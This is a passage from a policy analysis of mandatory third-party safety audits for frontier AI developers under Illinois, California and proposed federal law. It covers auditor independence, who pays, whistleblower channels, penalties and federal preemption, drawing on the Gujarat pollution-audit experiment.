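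The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to personnel, but the July text does not require private interviews. The Under Secretary could use the bill's rules on minimum standards to require them in the adequacy assessment of very large developers.

Auditors could also receive complaints directly throughout the year. They would understand a technical complaint faster than most state officials would, and could check it against records they already have. But employees may not trust a firm the developer pays, so this route should supplement reports to officials. Auditors would need a duty to record each complaint, investigate it or explain why not, and tell the regulator if the company obstructed their work.

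Finally, a credible complaint could lead to a special review, as in the tiered schedule described earlier. The Institute for Law & AI identifies a weakness in California, where an employee may lawfully warn the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law. A power to order a review would at least let the state find out whether the warning was correct.

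Protecting disclosures to auditors and requiring private interviews should come first, because both can be done within an audit that the developer must already pay for, without a new government office.

### Confidentiality

A complaint rarely needs to include the trade secrets or dangerous technical details that developers can reasonably worry employees will reveal. An employee can write, for example, that the company removed two tests from a plan on a particular date, and the auditor can then read the plan on the company's premises under existing security rules. This is much safer for the company than a leak to a reporter, which becomes more likely if employees have nowhere else to report a problem.

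Protecting the employee's identity is harder. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and that California's act does not expressly forbid them to try. If an auditor asks about two missing tests the day after a complaint, Dogwood can guess which scientist talked. The auditor could instead request every test plan from that quarter and interview the whole team. Regulators could also open some special reviews at random, so that a review would not necessarily mean someone had complained, although each random review would cost money and take auditors away from other work.

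Illinois also made a drafting mistake that could expose employees. The General Assembly exempted covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns the act's relationship with other laws. A court might correct the reference or find another exemption, but employees should not have to depend on that when deciding whether to write to the state.

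Companies may also object that private interviews will produce false accusations and expose their lawyers' confidential advice. An auditor can guard against false accusations by reporting only what records or other witnesses support, and by giving the accused a chance to respond. The auditor needs to know whether a test took place, not what a lawyer said about it, so the law could let employees withhold legal advice while still answering questions about the facts. If the facts were also protected, a company could bring a lawyer into every difficult release meeting and then refuse to discuss what happened there.

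## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditors

Under the Illinois act, Dogwood picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, and no official has to approve the choice. An auditor who hears from an employee that Dogwood skipped a biological test therefore has to report it about a client that can hire someone else the next year. California will register AI auditors from 2029, but developers will still pay them. In the best experiment on paid auditors, at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, certified auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. These false reports became much less common once researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

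### Four ways to decide who may audit

| Method | What an auditor must show | Who decides | How it can lose the right to audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois competence test | Competence, including experience with frontier safety experts | In practice, the developer | No procedure | Enacted; applies from 2028 |
| California register | Contact details, certifications, procedures and standards used | Nobody tests applicants | Removal from the register | Enacted; applies from 2029 |
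| FRONTIER Act licence, for IVOs only | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Under Secretary of Commerce | Compulsory revocation on any of six findings | Proposed |
| Accreditation under an oversight body | Certified staff and good quality management | Accreditation programme | Loss of accreditation | Proposed |

The Illinois General Assembly set the loosest test for auditors. A consultancy that once hired an expert in frontier model safety for a month could claim the experience the act requires. Dogwood would be the first to judge that claim, and it has little reason to be strict. As Malackowski and Malackowski point out, no board admits these auditors or disciplines them for poor work. (Both run an AI assurance company, which might benefit from a recognised profession.) But a loose test lets new firms start quickly, at a time when nobody knows which qualifications make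 a good AI auditor.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed it together with SB 813, a bill on third-party verification organisations. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Applicants pay a yearly fee and describe their services, certifications and methods. The agency doesn't examine them, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

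Registered auditors must use teams with the necessary skills, describe the limits of each audit and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 also protects employees who report their audit firm's violations to the state.

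The law covers more audits than its sponsors first proposed. An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute requires, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*. The final version covers any audit of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", so a voluntary check of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would count.

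An auditor doing the Illinois audit at a developer's San Francisco office might also have to register in California, since California law requires many of the same controls. But AB 1405 does not apply to audits required by a statute that became operative before it did. The Illinois audit requirement begins a year before California's registration rule, so the audit may be exempt.

At a hearing in July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce called a register without standards premature, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). A register is still useful without standards, because the state learns who the auditors are and can remove the worst. The greater danger is that customers will mistake a registration number for a qualification, especially because auditors must display the number in their advertisements.

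The licence under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is much harder to get. An applicant submits a plan with its proposed tests, its procedure for correcting weaknesses, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't define independence. An organisation whose whole income comes from AI developers would have trouble showing it, so the regulations would need to specify how much industry income is allowed.

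One ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that a model it verified fails the benefit-over-risk test, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, which helps to offset its wish to please the client. But the licence covers only the adequacy assessment of very large developers. The bill's compliance auditors need no licence and face almost the same competence test as auditors in Illinois.

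Brundage and colleagues propose private accreditation instead. Individuals would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialities such as biosecurity or information security. A separate non-profit would oversee the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to set standards for the auditors of listed American companies and inspect their work. A government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's credentials. The non-profit could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

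Virginia considered licensing IVOs, then decided to study the idea instead. As introduced, HB 797 would have had the state's information technology agency license them with help from a new advisory board (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The bill that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for such organisations. The commission must examine whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it only if it recommends a framework.

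Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs, reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Many legislators were evidently more willing to support a study than a licence. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026 but does not seem to have been published yet.

A register is enough at first for compliance audits. A licence makes more sense for audits that judge whether safeguards are adequate, because a bad judgement there is harder to detect afterwards. But screening auditors before they start work does little about the pressure they face once they have a client.

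### When the client pays

Suppose Dogwood pays its auditor $1.5 million a year. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, so a harsh report doesn't reduce this year's fee. But if Dogwood responds by hiring another firm, the auditor loses $6 million in fees over the next four years. Even an honest partner who wants to keep the client may find Dogwood's explanation of a missing test more convincing than a stranger would.

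The Illinois act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Dogwood and its audit firm cannot own any part of each other, for example. These rules are sensible, but they don't deal with the $6 million. The act sets no limit on how many years a firm may audit the same developer or how much of its income may come from one client.

Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Dogwood's auditor would need more than $10 million in total annual fees to stay under 15 per cent, and more than $15 million to stay under 10 per cent. A specialist firm with few possible clients may not reach either figure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn more of their income from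 other AI companies.

Consulting can create a larger conflict of interest than the audit itself. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen therefore had more than its audit fee to lose, and it sometimes audited systems it had helped to design. Illinois doesn't clearly prevent this. If a consulting contract doesn't count as a "financial interest", a firm could write Dogwood's framework and then audit Dogwood's compliance with it. Illinois should copy the rule in California's AB 1405, which forbids auditors to evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.

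Illinois has no rule on staff who move between auditors and developers. California restricts moves from developers to auditors more than moves the other way. An audit firm cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the developer. But legislators dropped an earlier ban on taking such a job within 12 months of the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer days later.

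A long ban in both directions would shrink an already small pool of experts. Many of them also hold shares in the AI companies they once worked for, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. Their proposal would also let recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. In Illinois, the ban on financial interests applies to the "third party" that the developer retains, which may mean only the audit firm. The audit report must at least list each team member's conflicts, so readers would learn about the shares.

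Dogwood could also ask severalFirms how they would interpret "substantially complied" and hire the most lenient. It could dismiss an auditor who was about to deliver an unfavorable report and hire another, because its duty to publish a report begins only when it receives one. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing. The new auditor should also have to speak to the old one before accepting the work.

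### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor they hire and pay. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants. On paper, the safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

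Even so, factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), usually less than the cost of taking the measurements and analysing them in a laboratory. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state regulator. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

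The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat visits.

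Near the end of the second year, the same agencies also repeated readings at a sample of the ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the actual pollution. Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract attention.

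Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent. Auditors also reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher than auditors at ordinary plants did. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each. So the improvement did not come from giving the work to more honest firms.

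Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator already kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and Duflo and colleagues think the owners realised that it would now get reliable reports.

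Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries. A well-known AI evaluator has more reputation to lose than a firm selling $200 reports, though reputation doesn't always remove the bias. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

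### Five to ten clients instead of 473

There seems to be no official count of the developers the Illinois audit will cover. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI. Several other companies, including Google and Meta, easily pass the revenue test, but outsiders can seldom be sure how much computation their models used. A reasonable guess for 2028 is five to ten developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers, which would make guessing unnecessary.

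Random assignment would be less effective in such a small market. If four audit firms were qualified and an official picked one at random to audit Dogwood each year, each firm would have a 68 per cent chance of auditing Dogwood at least once in four years. All four would have reason to stay on good terms with Dogwood in case it had consulting work to offer. If two of them had already advised Dogwood, the official could choose only between the other two. Changing auditors every year would also waste the months it takes to learn how a developer's systems work.

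An official could still take the choice away from Dogwood, for example by assigning an auditor for three years and forbidding Dogwood to dismiss the auditor without permission. The assignment need not be random, since some auditors will know much more about a particular developer's technology. The most important thing is that the auditor can't lose the second and third years' work over a harsh report in the first. The official would need to publish reasons for each choice, or developers might lobby for the auditors they prefer.

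Central payment would transfer well to AI audits. Developers would pay into a state fund, which would pay the auditor directly at a rate set before the work began. Eight developers paying $1.5 million each would give the fund $12 million a year. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect registration fees from large developers, so Congress could add audit fees. The current clause covers only the cost of registration.

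Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or business customers could pay. They do not recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress on one by the end of 2026. A public fund has a clear advantage for catastrophic risks, since an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to pay, and a disaster could cost far more than any policy covers.

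Repeat checks would need the most redesign. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place. A second team could also repeat much of an AI compliance audit, for example by rerunning a test on a saved copy of the model or checking whether a release form had two signatures before the launch. A judgement that senior safety staff have enough authority is harder to repeat. With eight audits a year, repeating 20 per cent of them would leave most auditors unchecked, so the second team should recheck some findings from every audit.

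If an auditor invented three of the 50 findings in its report, a second team that redid the work behind ten findings chosen at random would have a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one invented finding. Checking 20 would raise the chance to 79 per cent. An auditor that faced those odds of losing its licence would probably do the work. But Illinois would first have to require developers to keep the records needed to redo it.

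The accuracy bonus is the part least suited to AI audits. If auditors earned more for findings that a second team could confirm, they would spend their time checking dates and signatures and avoid the harder question of whether a test was any good. Threatening to revoke auditors' licences for careless work is safer, because an official can consider the whole audit.

Somebody also has to employ the second team. A full-sized PCAOB would be out of proportion for eight audits a year, but a small unit in an existing agency could do the job until the market grew. Inspections also have limits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the PCAOB has repeatedly found financial auditors following procedures mechanically and neglecting details. To keep an oversight body from favouring those it oversees, they want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They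 would also like several governments to appoint members, so that no single one could control it.

These changes would make auditors report more honestly, but they would not by themselves make developers safer. Factories in Gujarat had reason to expect penalties when a report showed very high pollution. But in Illinois, a finding of non-compliance leads to a penalty only if the attorney general decides to sue.

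### Are there enough specialists?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Among private organisations, METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had about 15 to 20, presumably including some who did not evaluate models. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body that an American developer can't simply hire as an auditor.

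As a rough illustration, annual audits of eight developers would take 40 person-years of work each year if each audit needed a team of ten for six months. If half of that work is checking records, which needs no expertise in frontier models, the rest would occupy 20 specialists full-time. The existing organisations could supply that many, though they would have to give up some of their research.

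The FRONTIER Act would add a continuing assessment for the largest companies. If four companies each needed 12 people all year, half of them specialists, the total number of specialists needed would rise to 44, more than the low estimate for METR and Apollo's combined staff.

Ten people may also be too few. METR used six to assess a single topic at Anthropic this autumn, and an auditor has to cover the whole framework. Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. Malackowski and Malackowski note that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would examine. They overstate the Illinois act in writing that it forbids this, because the act forbids a financial interest, and an unpaid research project probably isn't one. But even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose from a harsh report if it depends on the developer's goodwill for early access to models.

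Universities are the most obvious source of more auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Fear of lawsuits may discourage auditors, however. A developer that blamed a small audit firm's report for lost sales could sue for far more than the firm's fee, so the firm might turn down the riskiest developers. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, as long as it didn't excuse careless ones.

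### What accounting firms can add

Large accounting firms have the staff and money that evaluation organisations lack. They know how to draw samples, document evidence and defend a conclusion years later. They must follow professional rules on independence, and licensing boards can discipline them. Malackowski and Malackowski expect these firms to hire AI experts without much trouble, but to find it harder to fit that expertise into an audit method that meets professional standards.

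AB 1405 makes it easier for licensed accountants to enter the market. They have to register, but California treats them as meeting the new independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates their violations, rather than the agency that runs the AI register. This avoids two sets of rules for the same work, but the exemption also covers AB 1405's requirement that a team have the necessary specialist skills. The accountants' own code also requires competence, but an accountancy board may struggle to tell whether a team knew enough about biological testing.

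Many accounting firms also have conflicts of interest because they sell AI consulting. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm that earns money when a developer's product sells should not audit that developer, even if a court would not call the arrangement a financial interest under the Illinois act. If several of the largest firms have similar deals, a developer could have few auditors to choose from.

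The most practical arrangement for 2028 is a joint team, in which an accounting firm could check the records and internal controls while specialists rerun the model tests and judge whether those tests measured what the developer said they did. Illinois seems to allow this, since an auditor can qualify through experience "contracting with" experts.

One firm must answer for the whole report, because otherwise each partner may assume that the other checked the difficult part. The FRONTIER Act has a good rule for IVOs, which keeps the lead organisation fully responsible and holds its subcontractors to the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality. Neither Illinois law nor the bill's own compliance audit has such a rule, so an accounting firm could hire a specialist with a large stake in Dogwood and still comply by listing the conflict in its report.

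## Penalties and overlapping laws

Dogwood could save money in 2028 by refusing to hire an auditor. An audit would cost it about $1.5 million, but the largest fine Illinois can seek for a first violation is $1 million. The federal FRONTIER Act has the same limit but applies it to every day a violation continues, so a year without an audit could cost $365 million. The bill is also meant to stop Illinois from enforcing its own audit requirement.

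### How large the fines are

In Illinois, a first fine can be up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. For the smallest company that Illinois audits, which has just over $500 million in yearly revenue, those fines are at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue. Alder, with $8 billion in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million in a little over an hour.

| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
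| Missing audit | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million a day |
| Maximum for a first violation lasting a year | $1 million, if it counts as one violation | $365 million |
| The same, as a share of $500 million | 0.2 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Missing registration | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Defying an emergency order | No such order | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if wilful |
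| Who can sue over a missing audit | State attorney general only | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |

The Illinois General Assembly set a daily penalty for failing to register but not for failing to be audited, so a court would probably treat a skipped audit as one violation. A company that skipped five yearly audits and paid the maximum each time would owe $13 million in penalties, compared with $7.5 million in audit fees at Dogwood's rate. Most companies would probably still hire an auditor, because anyone could see if the report was missing from their websites.

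The federal maximum of $365 million could be too high for a small company. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires audits of some companies with little more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and the maximum fine is about seven times that. The bill gives courts no criteria for choosing a smaller fine, whereas Illinois bases the amount on the severity of the violation. The European Union's AI Act ties the maximum to the company's size. It allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder's maximum would be $240 million.

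The federal bill also lets attorneys general ask a court to order a developer to comply. Such an order may matter more than the fine, which a company could treat as a cost of doing business. The Illinois act doesn't mention such orders, though the attorney general might be able to seek them under other law.

Illinois's main penalties apply only to large developers. Birch, which has a powerful model but only $200 million in revenue, must report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under the act if it fails to. The federal fines cover frontier developers of every size.

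### Skipping the audit and failing it

Illinois can fine a large developer for not having an audit, but not for receiving a bad report. However, a bad report may reveal a punishable violation. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or not publishing a required document, including the audit report.

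Elm, for example, released a model with only one of the two signatures its framework requires. If the attorney general learns of this from Elm's audit report and sues, the state must prove that the second signature was missing, and Elm can dispute the auditor's account. Elm could be liable for up to $1 million, while Dogwood, which followed its much weaker framework, would owe nothing.

A developer might also hire an auditor and then withhold the test logs. Illinois punishes failure to have an audit "as required by" its audit clause, which entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary. Withholding such materials therefore probably counts as failing to have the required audit, as would hiring a firm with a financial interest in the developer.

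The FRONTIER Act likewise punishes a developer for failing to get an audit or for violating its framework, but not for a bad report in itself. Its daily fines are hard to apply to a broken promise because the bill doesn't specify when the violation ends. Elm's maximum fine would be $1 million if its violation ended on the day of the release, but $60 million if it continued until a second officer signed 60 days later. The possibility of the larger fine would give Elm's lawyers even more reason to remove the second signature from the framework.

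Daily fines work better for missing audits and overdue reports, because the company can stop the violation by complying. For broken framework commitments, Congress could copy Illinois and base the fine on severity.

Neither text fines an auditor for careless work. The federal bill forbids a licensed IVO to knowingly misrepresent its findings, but the main penalty is loss of its licence. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms could afford the risk of a billion-dollar claim. But the bill protects even a grossly careless IVO, so the threat of losing its licence has to be credible.

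### One audit for several laws

The duties in the Illinois act apply in addition to those under other laws (Section 30), so a developer still needs the Illinois audit even if it has had another. But the developer can use the same auditor and evidence for both. The auditor would check test results, release dates and signatures once, then write a separate conclusion for each law.

If Illinois and federal audits each cost $1.5 million and shared 80 per cent of the work, doing them together would cost $1.8 million instead of $3 million. Since the Single Audit Act of 1984, many organisations that receive federal grants have similarly had one audit covering all their federal programmes instead of one for each grant.

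The combined audit would have to cover everything that either law requires and apply each law's own definitions. Suppose a thief copies Dogwood's model weights, nobody is hurt, and Dogwood tells no official. The auditor would record the same facts for both laws but cite Dogwood for failing to report an incident only under the federal law.

With a combined audit, one careless auditor could mislead several governments at once. Regulators could reduce that risk by jointly paying a second team to recheck some of the findings.

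### When Illinois accepts federal compliance

Section 17 could spare developers some of the duplication if Congress passed a law that left the Illinois act in place. The state's emergency management agency would list on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets four conditions:

1. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter.
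2. It need not require developers to send those reports to Illinois.
3. Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act.
4. It requires large developers to have independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter.

The second item is a concession, since a federal rule can qualify whether or not Illinois receives the reports. The fourth is the hardest to meet. President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A voluntary government review would not satisfy a condition that requires independent audits. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit comes closer, but it covers incident reporting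 only if the developer's framework does, so the agency could reasonably reject it.

A developer that wants to rely on a listed federal rule must declare this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails that standard, it also violates the Illinois act. For example, if Dogwood makes the declaration and then has no audit, it could face both a federal penalty and an Illinois fine of up to $1 million.

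The stolen weights are a harder case. Illinois doesn't itself require Dogwood to report a theft that hurt nobody. But if Dogwood had chosen to rely on a federal rule that did require a report, failing to make one would violate the Illinois act too. The state might still be unable to fine Dogwood, because the penalty section lists particular failures and a breach of a federal standard isn't among them. The legislature could fix this by adding such a breach to the list.

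### What Congress could displace

The FRONTIER Act would largely remove the need for Section 17. Its preemption clause would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The laws it targets include the three state frontier laws, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

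States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and keep laws that don't target AI developers. The clause doesn't mention the safeguards themselves, so a state could arguably still require developers to take reasonable care, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. California's register of auditors might also survive, because it places duties on auditors, not developers.

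The word "new" could defeat the sponsors' purpose, because California could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new. The ban on enforcing state rules and the summary both support the opposite reading, but a court would give more weight to the text of the act than to a summary. Congress could settle the question by deleting "new" or naming the three laws.

The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework requirement that day, because the July text sets no later date for preemption. But developers covered by the bill would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The Illinois audit requirement, due to begin on 1 January 2028, would never take effect. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state duty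 in force until its federal replacement begins.

The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Cedar's largest model falls below 10^26 operations, so the company would not need a federal audit, but states still could not require it to undergo a catastrophic-risk audit.

In exchange for opting in, state attorneys general could sue under the federal act and seek up to $1 million a day. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement could end it.

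The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced more state law than the FRONTIER Act, but for less time. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development here means what a developer does before deployment. The freeze would have blocked California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to a document from Trahan's office cited in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's clause displacing state law covers only catastrophic risk but has no expiry date. The draft's freeze would have ended with its audit scheme, so states could have resumed regulating if Congress let both lapse.

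The federal floor in Trahan's November update may change the clause again, since a floor normally lets states set stricter rules.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte and Trahan also argued for wider protection, writing in an article quoted by DLA Piper that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough."

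The U.S. attorney general argued against a patchwork of state AI laws in a January memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo quotes Trump's claim that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

The patchwork argument is a weak objection to the Illinois audit, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The existing laws are also very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The states set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company can comply with all of them by always meeting the shortest. The argument would be much stronger if ten states wrote conflicting audit rules.

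The better argument for a national rule is that Congress can do things the states can't easily do. A federal regulator could combine auditors' findings with secret intelligence about terrorist groups and protect people in states that have no frontier AI law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). But Congress could write national rules without abolishing state ones.

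### The case for keeping state laws

When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he defended state action by saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many were "captive to special interests", Capitol News Illinois reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, and Tech Times reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also rejected it.

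Congress has already refused broader preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed. If the moratorium had survived, Illinois might never have enacted its audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause could not have been copied from an enacted law.

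States can also respond if federal rules, such as the compute threshold, become outdated. Preemption would make them wait for Congress.

A narrower clause would meet most of the legitimate concerns on both sides. It would override a state's audit requirement only for developers that have a federal audit, and only once that audit begins. Alder would then face one audit regime, while states could still decide what to do about Cedar. State requirements would still differ somewhat, but mainly for companies that Congress had chosen not to audit.

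In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, though she thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

### The administration's action against state laws

The Trump administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set out a process for discouraging and challenging them, and the Justice Department created a task force to bring lawsuits. The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

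None of this cancels the Illinois audit. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in effect unless a court strikes them down or Congress displaces them. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* adds that no act of Congress backs the task force's effort to make the rules uniform, as one did for airline deregulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal preemption effort since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

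The administration's first court challenge concerned a different kind of law, a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the act in May, before it took effect.

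The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws as of early December 2026. Its equal-protection argument would be of little use against them, because they don't regulate discrimination. The department could claim that they burden interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Illinois likewise applies the same audit rule to developers wherever they are based.

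A free-speech challenge may be more promising, since the state laws make companies publish statements about their own risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial content. Illinois could reply that an audit report concerns facts about safety rather than opinions about controversial speech. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish, the state could argue for an audit whose results go only to officials.

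## Mandatory audits or a market for them

Even without a legal duty, a developer might hire an auditor because a customer, insurer or investor requires an audit. In September 2026, California chose to encourage this market through SB 813, which sets up official recognition for AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. Voluntary audits can improve products for the people who buy them, but they are a poor substitute for a mandate when most victims of a disaster would be people who have no dealings with the company. A mandate can also fail. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits at only 18.

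### Who would ask for an audit

Business software already has a market for audits. Companies that store other firms' data commonly hire accountants to write a SOC 2 report, which examines their security controls under AICPA standards. No general law requires the report, but many corporate customers won't sign a contract without one. A bank choosing an AI model could insist on a similar audit, but it would mainly want to know whether the model leaks data or misstates account balances. As a buyer, it would have little reason to ask whether the model helps a stranger make a pathogen.

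Insurers have a longer record of inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. The AI Underwriting Company is trying something similar with AI agents, which it tests against its own standard. But an insurer can refuse to cover a risk, and then it has no reason to inspect it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

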